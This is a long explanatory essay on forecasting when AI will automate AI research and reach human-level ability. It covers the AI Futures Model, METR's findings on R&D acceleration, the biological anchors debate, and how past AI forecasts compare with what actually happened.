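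Better research then makes the software more efficient, which raises effective compute and in turn improves the AI's research taste. This loop speeds up if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, and slows down if it doesn't. With the median settings of Eli Lifland, another of the model's creators, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. If the first doubling took 10 months, the next two would take 12 and about 14. But in 38% of the simulations the doublings get shorter, and some of those simulations lead to superintelligence within months.

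The structure of such a model can matter more than new data. At its median settings, the same group's April 2025 model put full automation of coding in January 2027, while the new one put it in December 2031, almost five years later. The project attributes only about one of those years to revised estimates, mostly of time horizons. Two came from lowering the modeled help that AI gives to research before coding is fully automated, partly because the old model ignored diminishing returns and contained a programming error. The other two came from projecting slower growth in computing power and staff, and from including the computing power that experiments need.

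The simulation's creators also used their own judgment to adjust its results before publishing their probabilities. Lifland moved the model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides.

Kwa's much simpler model provides a partial check on the AI Futures Model. It has 8 inputs instead of 33, ignores time horizons and research taste, and assumes that AI never fully automates AI R&D. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work almost instantly and people do the rest, research speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − *f*), so automating half the work doubles the speed and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Kwa's median for 99% automation was 2032. The similar date is some evidence that the AI Futures Model's forecast doesn't depend on its complexity, but weaker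 evidence that its inputs are right, because Kwa took many of his from the same sources. He also couldn't test his model on the past, since AI automated very little research before 2025.

### April and August 2026

In April, Kokotajlo moved his AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues said the main reasons were METR's new task suite and the strong results of new models. At the same time, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one.

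In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about one hour. Under the simple formula, reaching three work years from there takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old pace and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one work year reduces the 50 months to 44, which gives October 2029. The shorter doubling time, for which Kokotajlo had new data, therefore moves the date 19 months earlier, about three times as much as the lower requirement, which was a matter of judgment. His median is more than a year earlier than October 2029, presumably because the AI Futures Model also includes shrinking doubling times and automated research.

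In August, Lifland and colleagues added two ways of locating the AC that don't need a time horizon. They prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an AC. This gives

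5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

or May 2028. The required level matters much less than it does for time horizons. Using 32, the full model's median, would add less than four months. The present level is the weak point:

| Uplift today | Basis | Months to an AC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of an experiment by METR | 44 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | 13 |

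METR thinks its experiment gave too low a figure, because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. The staff survey's figure is probably too high. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that the results were of little use as evidence about risk, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers about speed-ups. As with time horizons, a constant exaggeration wouldn't affect the estimated doubling time, but if employees grow more enthusiastic as the tools improve, the estimate will also be too short.

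The second addition was revenue. In the project's simplest version, from December 2025, leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually, which would take it to $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated growth of 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized 8-fold in early 2026. At 8-fold, the same extrapolation reaches $100 trillion in early 2030. Revenue is useful because it reflects what customers pay for real work, including work that no benchmark covers. But every earlier technology boom leveled off long before it made up most of the economy, and nobody knows what revenue would correspond to an AC.

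Time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the AC, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had produced the dates, because the same three people chose the inputs for all of them. They still disagreed a good deal with one another:

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance of an AC by | 50% by | 90% by |
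|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three use the same model and evidence, yet their 90% dates are 40 years apart. The forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. That assumption became less safe in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

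### METR looks inside Anthropic

On November 5, METR published the most direct evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Over 11 weeks, its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models. They also interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Their main public measure was an internal version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that yearly growth on this index rose from about 15 points to about 29, a factor of 1.9 with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about test difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica adds that the figure fell to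 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI's part of the increase is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. At the ends of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.6.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. METR concluded that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, but the public version of the report omits the supporting evidence.

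Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the released models alone could be showing steady progress with a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos arrived, rather than a steeper trend. This matters for extrapolation because a jump brings a milestone forward once, while a steeper trend keeps bringing it closer. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump.

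### How the forecasts changed in November

Five days later, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now expected a SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every mental task before 2028.

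METR's estimate was unlikely under their model. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the August version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. The estimate concerned the help AI gives to research before it can do all the coding, an effect the group had reduced in its rebuilt model.

They responded in two ways. One was to keep the model but discard every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate. The remaining simulations had a median SAR date of February 2027. Requiring them also to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the date later, because it ruled out many of the fastest-growing runs. Filtering is a legitimate way to learn from evidence, but when the model considered that evidence so unlikely, the result depends on a small and unusual group of simulations. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 400 runs out of 10,000 would remain.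 They come from the extremes of the input ranges, and forecasters usually choose those extremes with the least care.

The other response was to set simpler extrapolations beside the model:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
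| Extending the share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending how much extra speed-up each point on Epoch's index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if AI can keep accelerating its own software research | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

These dates agree more closely than AI forecasts usually do, but most depend on data from one company over roughly one year, and several use METR's estimate directly. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, many of the dates will be too early for the same reason.

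### What a twofold speed-up implies

Doubling the overall rate of progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that progress comes from better software and more training computation. If each normally contributes half and computation keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If software normally contributes two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

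Software research needs both labor and experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so if computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, a software speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labor, the square of the speed-up. Cotra's final estimate is about 10 times as much labor, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's employees report a speed-up of about 12 times.

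The match is striking, but Cotra's figure is very uncertain and the employees' figure is self-reported. The other public data are no more reliable. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026) argued that if the new code is as good as the old, an eightfold increase implies that researchers get more than twice as much done. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

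Growth in computing power for experiments could also explain part of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings and later came to think this growth was a likely driver. METR's claim concerns training computation, which is a separate use of the chips. In Cotra's model, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes 6.25 times the labor if experiments get no extra computing power, but only about three times the labor if they get twice as much as the old trend would have given them. In that case, part of the acceleration would come from buying or reassigning chips, and would last only as long as the company could keep doing so.

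### Sooner, or explosive?

METR's report could mean that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected, or that progress will explode once it has. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who has built several models of AI progress, treats these as separate conclusions and finds the evidence for the first much stronger. He reasons that because AI is already better at research than he had realized, and improving faster, full automation must be closer.

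An explosion requires a loop in which better AI supplies more research labor, which produces more research, which produces still better AI. Each round must be quicker than the last, even if computing power stays fixed. Davidson now thinks the link from better AI to more labor is much stronger than before, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful work. The link from research to better AI looks only slightly stronger.

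Scarce computing power could limit how much research progress extra labor produces. Some economists expected it to cancel out almost any gain in labor. Davidson considers that view refuted because progress roughly doubled anyway, although this assumes that Tadepalli is wrong about experiments. A bottleneck could still plausibly appear later. METR foresaw none in the coming year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* says that even millions of automated researchers might not bring a rapid explosion, because research can be split into only so many parallel pieces. Davidson concludes that the question "still could go either way", and adds that fully automated research would probably make progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion.

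Tadepalli also objects to the step from a SAR to AI that beats experts at everything. In the AI Futures Model, this step is a continuation of the same progress. People who expect it to take longer often argue that AI companies will need to collect data in fields outside AI research, and METR's report has no evidence on that. The project describes its conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. Its 35% to 65% probability of expert-beating AI before 2028 therefore has much less support than its date for a SAR.

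Work that is hard to check could also delay the SAR itself. METR's twofold figure is for well-specified tasks, whereas a SAR must choose research directions as well as the best people do. In Wang's November test, the newest models picked the better of two research proposals no more often than chance. The AI Futures Project had no direct measurements of research taste when it built its model, so it estimated how fast AI's taste would improve from how fast AI had passed through the human range on other skills. The straight-line extrapolation that gives July or September 2027 therefore assumes that judgment improves much as other skills have, and it extends a quantity that nobody has measured for long.

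## Can the human brain show how much computing is needed?

Every extrapolation in the last section depends on a required level that somebody had to guess, such as a time horizon of one work year or a coding uplift of 20. An older method takes the required level from biology. Forecasters estimate how much computation it took to produce a human brain, then work out when AI developers will be able to afford that much.

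The argument is that a brain does human-level work on about 20 watts after a few decades of learning, so some finite amount of computing must be enough. This is an upper bound on the resources that human-level AI requires, and a cleverer design might need far less. It doesn't limit how well AI can perform.

Even the bound is disputed, because computing power is enough only for people who know how to use it. Someone given a modern data center in 1950 could not have built a chatbot with it. The brain's computation is a bound only for an engineer who already has the brain's software, which nobody has.

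### How much a brain computes

Computing is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating how many FLOP per second would match the brain's performance.

Carlsmith gives the most weight to modeling the brain's mechanisms. A rough version of the calculation multiplies the number of synapses, or connections between neurons (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵), by the signals each passes on per second (0.1 to 1) and the FLOP needed for each signal (1 to 100). The low figures give 10¹³ FLOP per second, and the high ones give 10¹⁷. Another approach starts with the computing AI uses to imitate one part of the brain, such as part of the visual system, and scales it up to the whole brain.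 Carlsmith trusts this less, partly because nobody is sure what the visual cortex does.

Physics suggests an upper limit on the computing needed to match the brain. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Turning this into a limit on FLOP requires assuming that the brain erases at least about one bit for each operation a computer would need. Carlsmith finds arguments of this kind persuasive but not conclusive.

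The conclusion is that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, "given the right software", and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is required. In 2020, a chip that performed 10¹⁴ FLOP per second cost about $10,000, so $100,000 would have bought 10¹⁵. No AI at the time could do most human jobs, mainly because the software didn't exist, though memory was also a limitation.

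### From running a brain to training one

Developers now create AI software by training it, which takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that needs 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, therefore estimated the computation needed to train a "transformative" model. Cotra defined a transformative model as one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so this milestone is based on impact and differs from HLMI.

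It isn't obvious what counts as training a brain, so Cotra used six reference points, or "biological anchors". Epoch AI's summary of the report gives a median and a weight for each:

| Anchor | Computation it counts | Median FLOP | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-like network, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% | 20% |
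| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% | 30% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same as the short horizon, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 60% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% | 80% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 90% |

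The last 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a human brain performs by age 32. That is about 10⁹ seconds, so at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra's median is ten thousand times higher, because engineered systems are often less efficient than natural ones and because a figure near 10²⁴ would imply that some AI systems of 2020 already had a good chance of being transformative.

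The evolution anchor treats natural selection as a search for intelligence. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm. The total of 10⁴¹ FLOP over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons implies about 10⁴ FLOP per second per creature.

An estimate of the computation evolution used may be too low to serve as an upper bound, even though blind search did produce brains. It leaves out the environment the evolving creatures lived in, which a developer might have to simulate. Evolution may also have been lucky. Even if intelligence arises on only one planet in a billion, anyone asking the question lives on a planet where it did, so evolution's success here doesn't show that repeating the search would work.

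Cotra put most of the weight on the three neural network anchors. They assume a network that does as much computation as a brain for each second's worth of data and needs the usual amount of training data for its size. That amount depends on how long it takes to tell whether a change to the network improved it, which Cotra called the effective horizon length. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one that learns to run a company might wait years. A horizon a thousand times longer requires roughly a thousand times more computation, and Cotra considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

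### When could a developer afford it?

The anchors give a probability distribution over the computation required. To get a date, Cotra compared it with what the best-funded project could afford:

probability by a given year = probability that the computation required ≤ the effective compute affordable that year.

The required computation is the amount needed with 2020 algorithms. Later improvements in algorithms count as extra compute, so the effective compute a developer can afford is the money spent, times the FLOP each dollar buys, times the improvement in algorithms since 2020. If a developer in 2030 can spend $10 billion, a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP and algorithms are ten times as efficient as in 2020, the developer can afford 10²⁹ effective FLOP.

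Cotra expected the price of computing to halve about every 2.5 years and better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years. From 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Taking 2.5 years for algorithms, these trends add up to

1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2 = 1.3 doublings a year,

or growth of about 2.5-fold a year and tenfold every 2.5 years. Once spending reaches its limit, 0.8 doublings a year remain, or about tenfold every four years.

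Suppose that spending reaches its limit in 2040, and treat each anchor as a single number instead of a range:

| Year | Affordable effective compute | Anchors newly within reach | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10²⁹ | Lifetime | 5% |
| 2040 | 10³³ | Short horizon, genome | 30% |
| 2050 | 3 × 10³⁵ | Medium horizon | 60% |
| 2060 | 10³⁸ | Long horizon | 80% |

The median is 2046, when affordable compute reaches the medium-horizon anchor. Cotra's full model gave probabilities of 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Its probabilities for the later dates are lower than the table's partly because she assumed that hardware and algorithms would eventually stop improving. She described the report's estimates as "very much in flux", and in 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

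The model predicts when the computation becomes affordable, not when transformative AI arrives. Cotra thought its probabilities were too high for the next few years, when other obstacles, such as regulation, could hold developers back. She thought they were too low for distant years, because somebody would probably have found a cheaper method by then.

### Which inputs were wrong?

It is too early to check the 2050 median, but its inputs can already be compared with what happened. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices. She made a smaller error by not accounting for training runs getting longer.

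Cotra's big mistake was expecting algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year, when their efficiency roughly tripled each year. Over five years, the expected rate compounds to a factor of 3.7 and the actual rate to a factor of 243.

Cotra's main evidence was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on a narrow task with a clear score than they would on general intelligence. That adjustment accounts for only about a third of her error. The rest came from the study, since later research showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier had become easy. Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

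Physical computation also grew faster, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten puts the expected growth at 3.6-fold, while the doubling times above give 2.5-fold for the years after 2025. Either error is large enough to move the forecast by more than a decade. In the round-number example, effective compute is 10²⁷ in 2025. If it then grew tenfold a year, the median would move from 2046 to 2032 with the anchors unchanged.

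Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) warns that modest changes to the biological estimates can shift the date by decades. That is true when growth is slow, as in the example, where developers can afford the lifetime anchor in 2027 and the evolution anchor 45 years later, in 2072. If growth were tenfold a year, the gap would be 13 years, although spending is unlikely to grow fast enough to sustain that pace for so long.

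A 2025 recalculation by John Crox used newer data to change both the growth rates and the computation requirement in Tom Davidson's successor to the biological anchors model. Faster growth alone moved the forecast from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift, to 2030, came from cutting the computation required for full automation from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP, based on a guess about how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already automate. Astral Codex Ten cites the recalculation as evidence that the biological anchors were right and only the growth rates were wrong, but the anchors were meant to supply the computation requirement, which changed by nearly four orders of magnitude.

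Astral Codex Ten also argues that METR's time horizons rule out the short-horizon anchor, since AI can already do tasks that take people much longer than seconds and still isn't transformative. But this confuses METR's horizon, which is how long a task takes a person, with Cotra's, which is how long training takes to show whether a change helped. Language models learn mostly from almost immediate feedback, and some can now complete tasks that take a person a week. If anything, that suggests that training on short feedback can produce more capable models than Cotra expected.

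The report's forecast was also overconfident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2022 that Cotra had used single values for the rates at which hardware and algorithms improve. If she had used ranges, as in a Monte Carlo simulation, some runs would have included much faster algorithmic progress, and she would have given early dates more probability.

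### Yudkowsky's objection

A more basic criticism is that the calculation shouldn't use any biological number. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that brains and AI systems use computation too differently for one to show how much the other needs. By analogy, he notes that a brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts.

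Yudkowsky's first example of the mistake is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second. Moravec predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. They reached that speed several years early, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky argues that the arrival date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing AI requires at each level of knowledge, and that Moravec could graph only the available computing. Since knowledge accumulates, an estimate of the computing required will also tend to be too high if it is based on today's methods.

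Cotra's model assumes that better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power needed by the same basic method. Yudkowsky tested this assumption on AlphaGo. If algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, the methods of 2006 should have been able to reach professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power. He found this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers. Later measurements found that efficiency tripled each year, which would make the factor about 59,000 over ten years. That is less absurd, but if the old methods didn't work at that scale at all, no amount of extra computing power would have been enough.

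Yudkowsky also mocked the date, citing an old joke that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away. The 2020 report's median was 30 years away. This match is a reason to be suspicious of the estimate, but it doesn't refute it, and Cotra's 2022 median was only 18 years away.

Her defenders answer that the report gives a loose upper bound, not a description of how AI will be built. If training a brain-sized network would work, transformative AI should arrive by the time somebody can afford it, and sooner if anyone finds a cheaper way. Holden Karnofsky, then of Open Philanthropy, makes a similar point on his blog Cold Takes without relying on a median. He argues that this century, computing will probably go from too scarce to run a human-sized model to "extremely plentiful", even by quite conservative estimates of what AI needs.

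Yudkowsky replied that the bound holds only if the compute-intensive method works, which he doubted. He guessed that a scaled-up version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Today's models are far beyond that level, but they don't cleanly test his guess, because it was about the training methods of 2021 and developers also train today's models by reinforcement learning.

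The energy comparison also has a weakness, because AI performance has improved fairly predictably as training computation has grown. This gives forecasters a reason to track computation rather than energy use. But the pattern doesn't show how much computation human-level AI would need. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore much stronger against the anchors than against using computation to measure progress.

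Astral Codex Ten argues that progress since 2020 "really has come from compute" and that the new kind of method Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. But by its own figures, physical computation grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so better algorithms accounted for nearly half of the growth in effective compute. Yudkowsky was right that knowledge would matter more than the report assumed, and that 2050 was probably too late.

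### An upper bound without the brain

Epoch AI's "Direct Approach", which Sarma and colleagues attribute to Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), replaces biological reference points with evidence from language models. It uses scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past models that relate a model's error in predicting text to the computation used to train it. Some error will always remain, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. Any error beyond that measures how far the model's writing differs from a human's.

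That difference determines how much text a perfect judge would need to tell the two apart. In an invented example, if each word of a model's writing shifts the judge's odds by an average of 1% towards "machine", a judge starting from even odds needs about 230 words to reach ten to one. If a hundredfold increase in training computation halves the difference, the judge needs about 460 words.

The difference has to shrink 43-fold before the judge needs 10,000 words, about the length of a research paper. That takes 5.4 halvings, or about 11 orders of magnitude more computation. If the first model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a model that meets this standard would take about 10³⁶. A forecaster can then estimate, as Cotra does, when a developer will be able to afford that much computation.

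The result is an upper bound because a model whose papers were indistinguishable from scientists' papers could presumably do the scientists' work, or at least the part that goes into writing. The true requirement may be far lower. A model might do good research even if its punctuation distinguished its papers from a scientist's, and AI has solved open problems in mathematics without learning to write exactly like a mathematician. The bound fails if the scaling law breaks down somewhere in those 11 orders of magnitude, or if a model can match ordinary text without being able to make new discoveries.

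The AI Futures Project considers benchmarks better than brain comparisons for estimating how much computing a milestone requires. Benchmarks show what AI systems can do at known levels of effective compute, which biological anchors cannot. But someone still has to judge what benchmark score a milestone requires.

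## How accurate have past forecasts been?

Nobody can yet score a median of 2047 or 2050, but many shorter forecasts about AI have come due since 2016.

### Named tasks from 2016 and 2023

In the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks. Levermore (2023) checked the forecasts for all 32 in February 2023, using the median number of years respondents gave for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that each task would be feasible. Since the survey counted a task as feasible once a lab could build the system within a year, Levermore took a public demonstration by February 2023 as a sign that the task had become feasible by early 2022, about five and a half years after the survey.

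By this standard, AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, and Levermore estimates that respondents had expected about 9. Six of the tasks show how varied the results were:

| Task | 50% chance by | Done by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | Yes |
| Beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | No |
| Fold laundry as well as a clothing store employee | Late 2021 | No |
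| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | Yes |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical human | 2026 | Yes |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | No |

The total was close partly because errors canceled out. Respondents had given eight tasks at least an even chance. Levermore's estimates imply that AI should have achieved about five of these, and it achieved four. Of the other 24 tasks, it should have achieved about four, and it achieved six. AI progressed faster than expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

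The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. When Levermore multiplied every predicted wait by 1.5, to simulate more cautious respondents, the score worsened to 0.27. Dividing every wait by 1.5, to simulate more optimistic ones, worsened it to 0.29. So as of early 2023, the predicted dates were neither too early nor too late overall.

However, 0.21 is not an impressive score. A forecaster who expected nine successes but had no idea which tasks they would be could have given all 32 tasks a 28% chance and scored about 0.22. Levermore's method is somewhat unfair to the experts, because it rounds their probabilities down. If respondents gave a task a 10% chance within 3 years and 50% within 10, Levermore used 10% as their forecast for five and a half years. Deciding which tasks AI had done also took judgment, and Levermore's 90% range for the number completed was 7 to 15.

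In the same survey, Grace and colleagues reported a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within nine years, by 2025. That year passed without HLMI, but this provides almost no evidence about the survey's probabilities for other years.

Most dates forecast in the 2023 survey have not yet arrived. Respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able to do several tasks by 2028, including building a payment processing site from scratch. AI can now finish some software projects that take a person a work week, so it probably reached the payment site milestone on time or early.

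### Mathematics, decades early

The largest errors concern mathematics. The 2016 respondents expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants around 2050 and to produce theorems fit for top journals around 2059. AI systems earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and have since solved problems far harder than those in any student contest, so AI has almost certainly reached the Putnam milestone more than 20 years early. It is less clear whether AI has reached the theorem milestone, because that also requires it to come up with the theorems.

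Researchers hadn't moved these dates much by the end of 2024. According to Todd, the median respondent in that December's round of the survey, presented in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey and about 28 years earlier than the median forecast. A proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

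Other forecasters were more accurate, though few did well. Todd gave such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of the experts on the LEAP panel gave it at least an 81% chance by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, a forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

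Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had only 17 forecasters. Their median date was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. The question also requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The forecasters may therefore have expected AI to find a proof some years before their median date, and the question could stay open long after a proof appeared.

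### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) says that 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group persuaded the other much in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

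By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyzes. Four concerned AI's results on tests, and both groups had considered the actual results unlikely:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
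| Its score on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts came closer on all four, although their 8.6% forecast for a gold medal at the Olympiad was still poor, given that it happened. They had considered the medal almost four times as likely as the superforecasters had, but the two groups' Brier scores on that question were similar, at 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters.

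Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did, and the experts again overestimated by more. The superforecasters had expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

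Individual participants in both groups did much better than a sample of the educated public, but failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy substantially. The median was probably somewhat better than assuming no change, but no better than extending the trend.

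Tournament participants also forecast long-range dates. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives a median date for "advanced AI" of 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. The experts underestimated AI progress less, but that is weak grounds for preferring their date. Only about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts answered, and the experts' 90% range, from 2029 to 2097, includes the superforecasters' median. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views of long-term risks.

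### Who underestimated the last 18 months?

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, the public and AI company leaders with 18 months of progress. Todd had also made forecasts, some as a member of LEAP.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
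| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

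Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic, and advances they predicted within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

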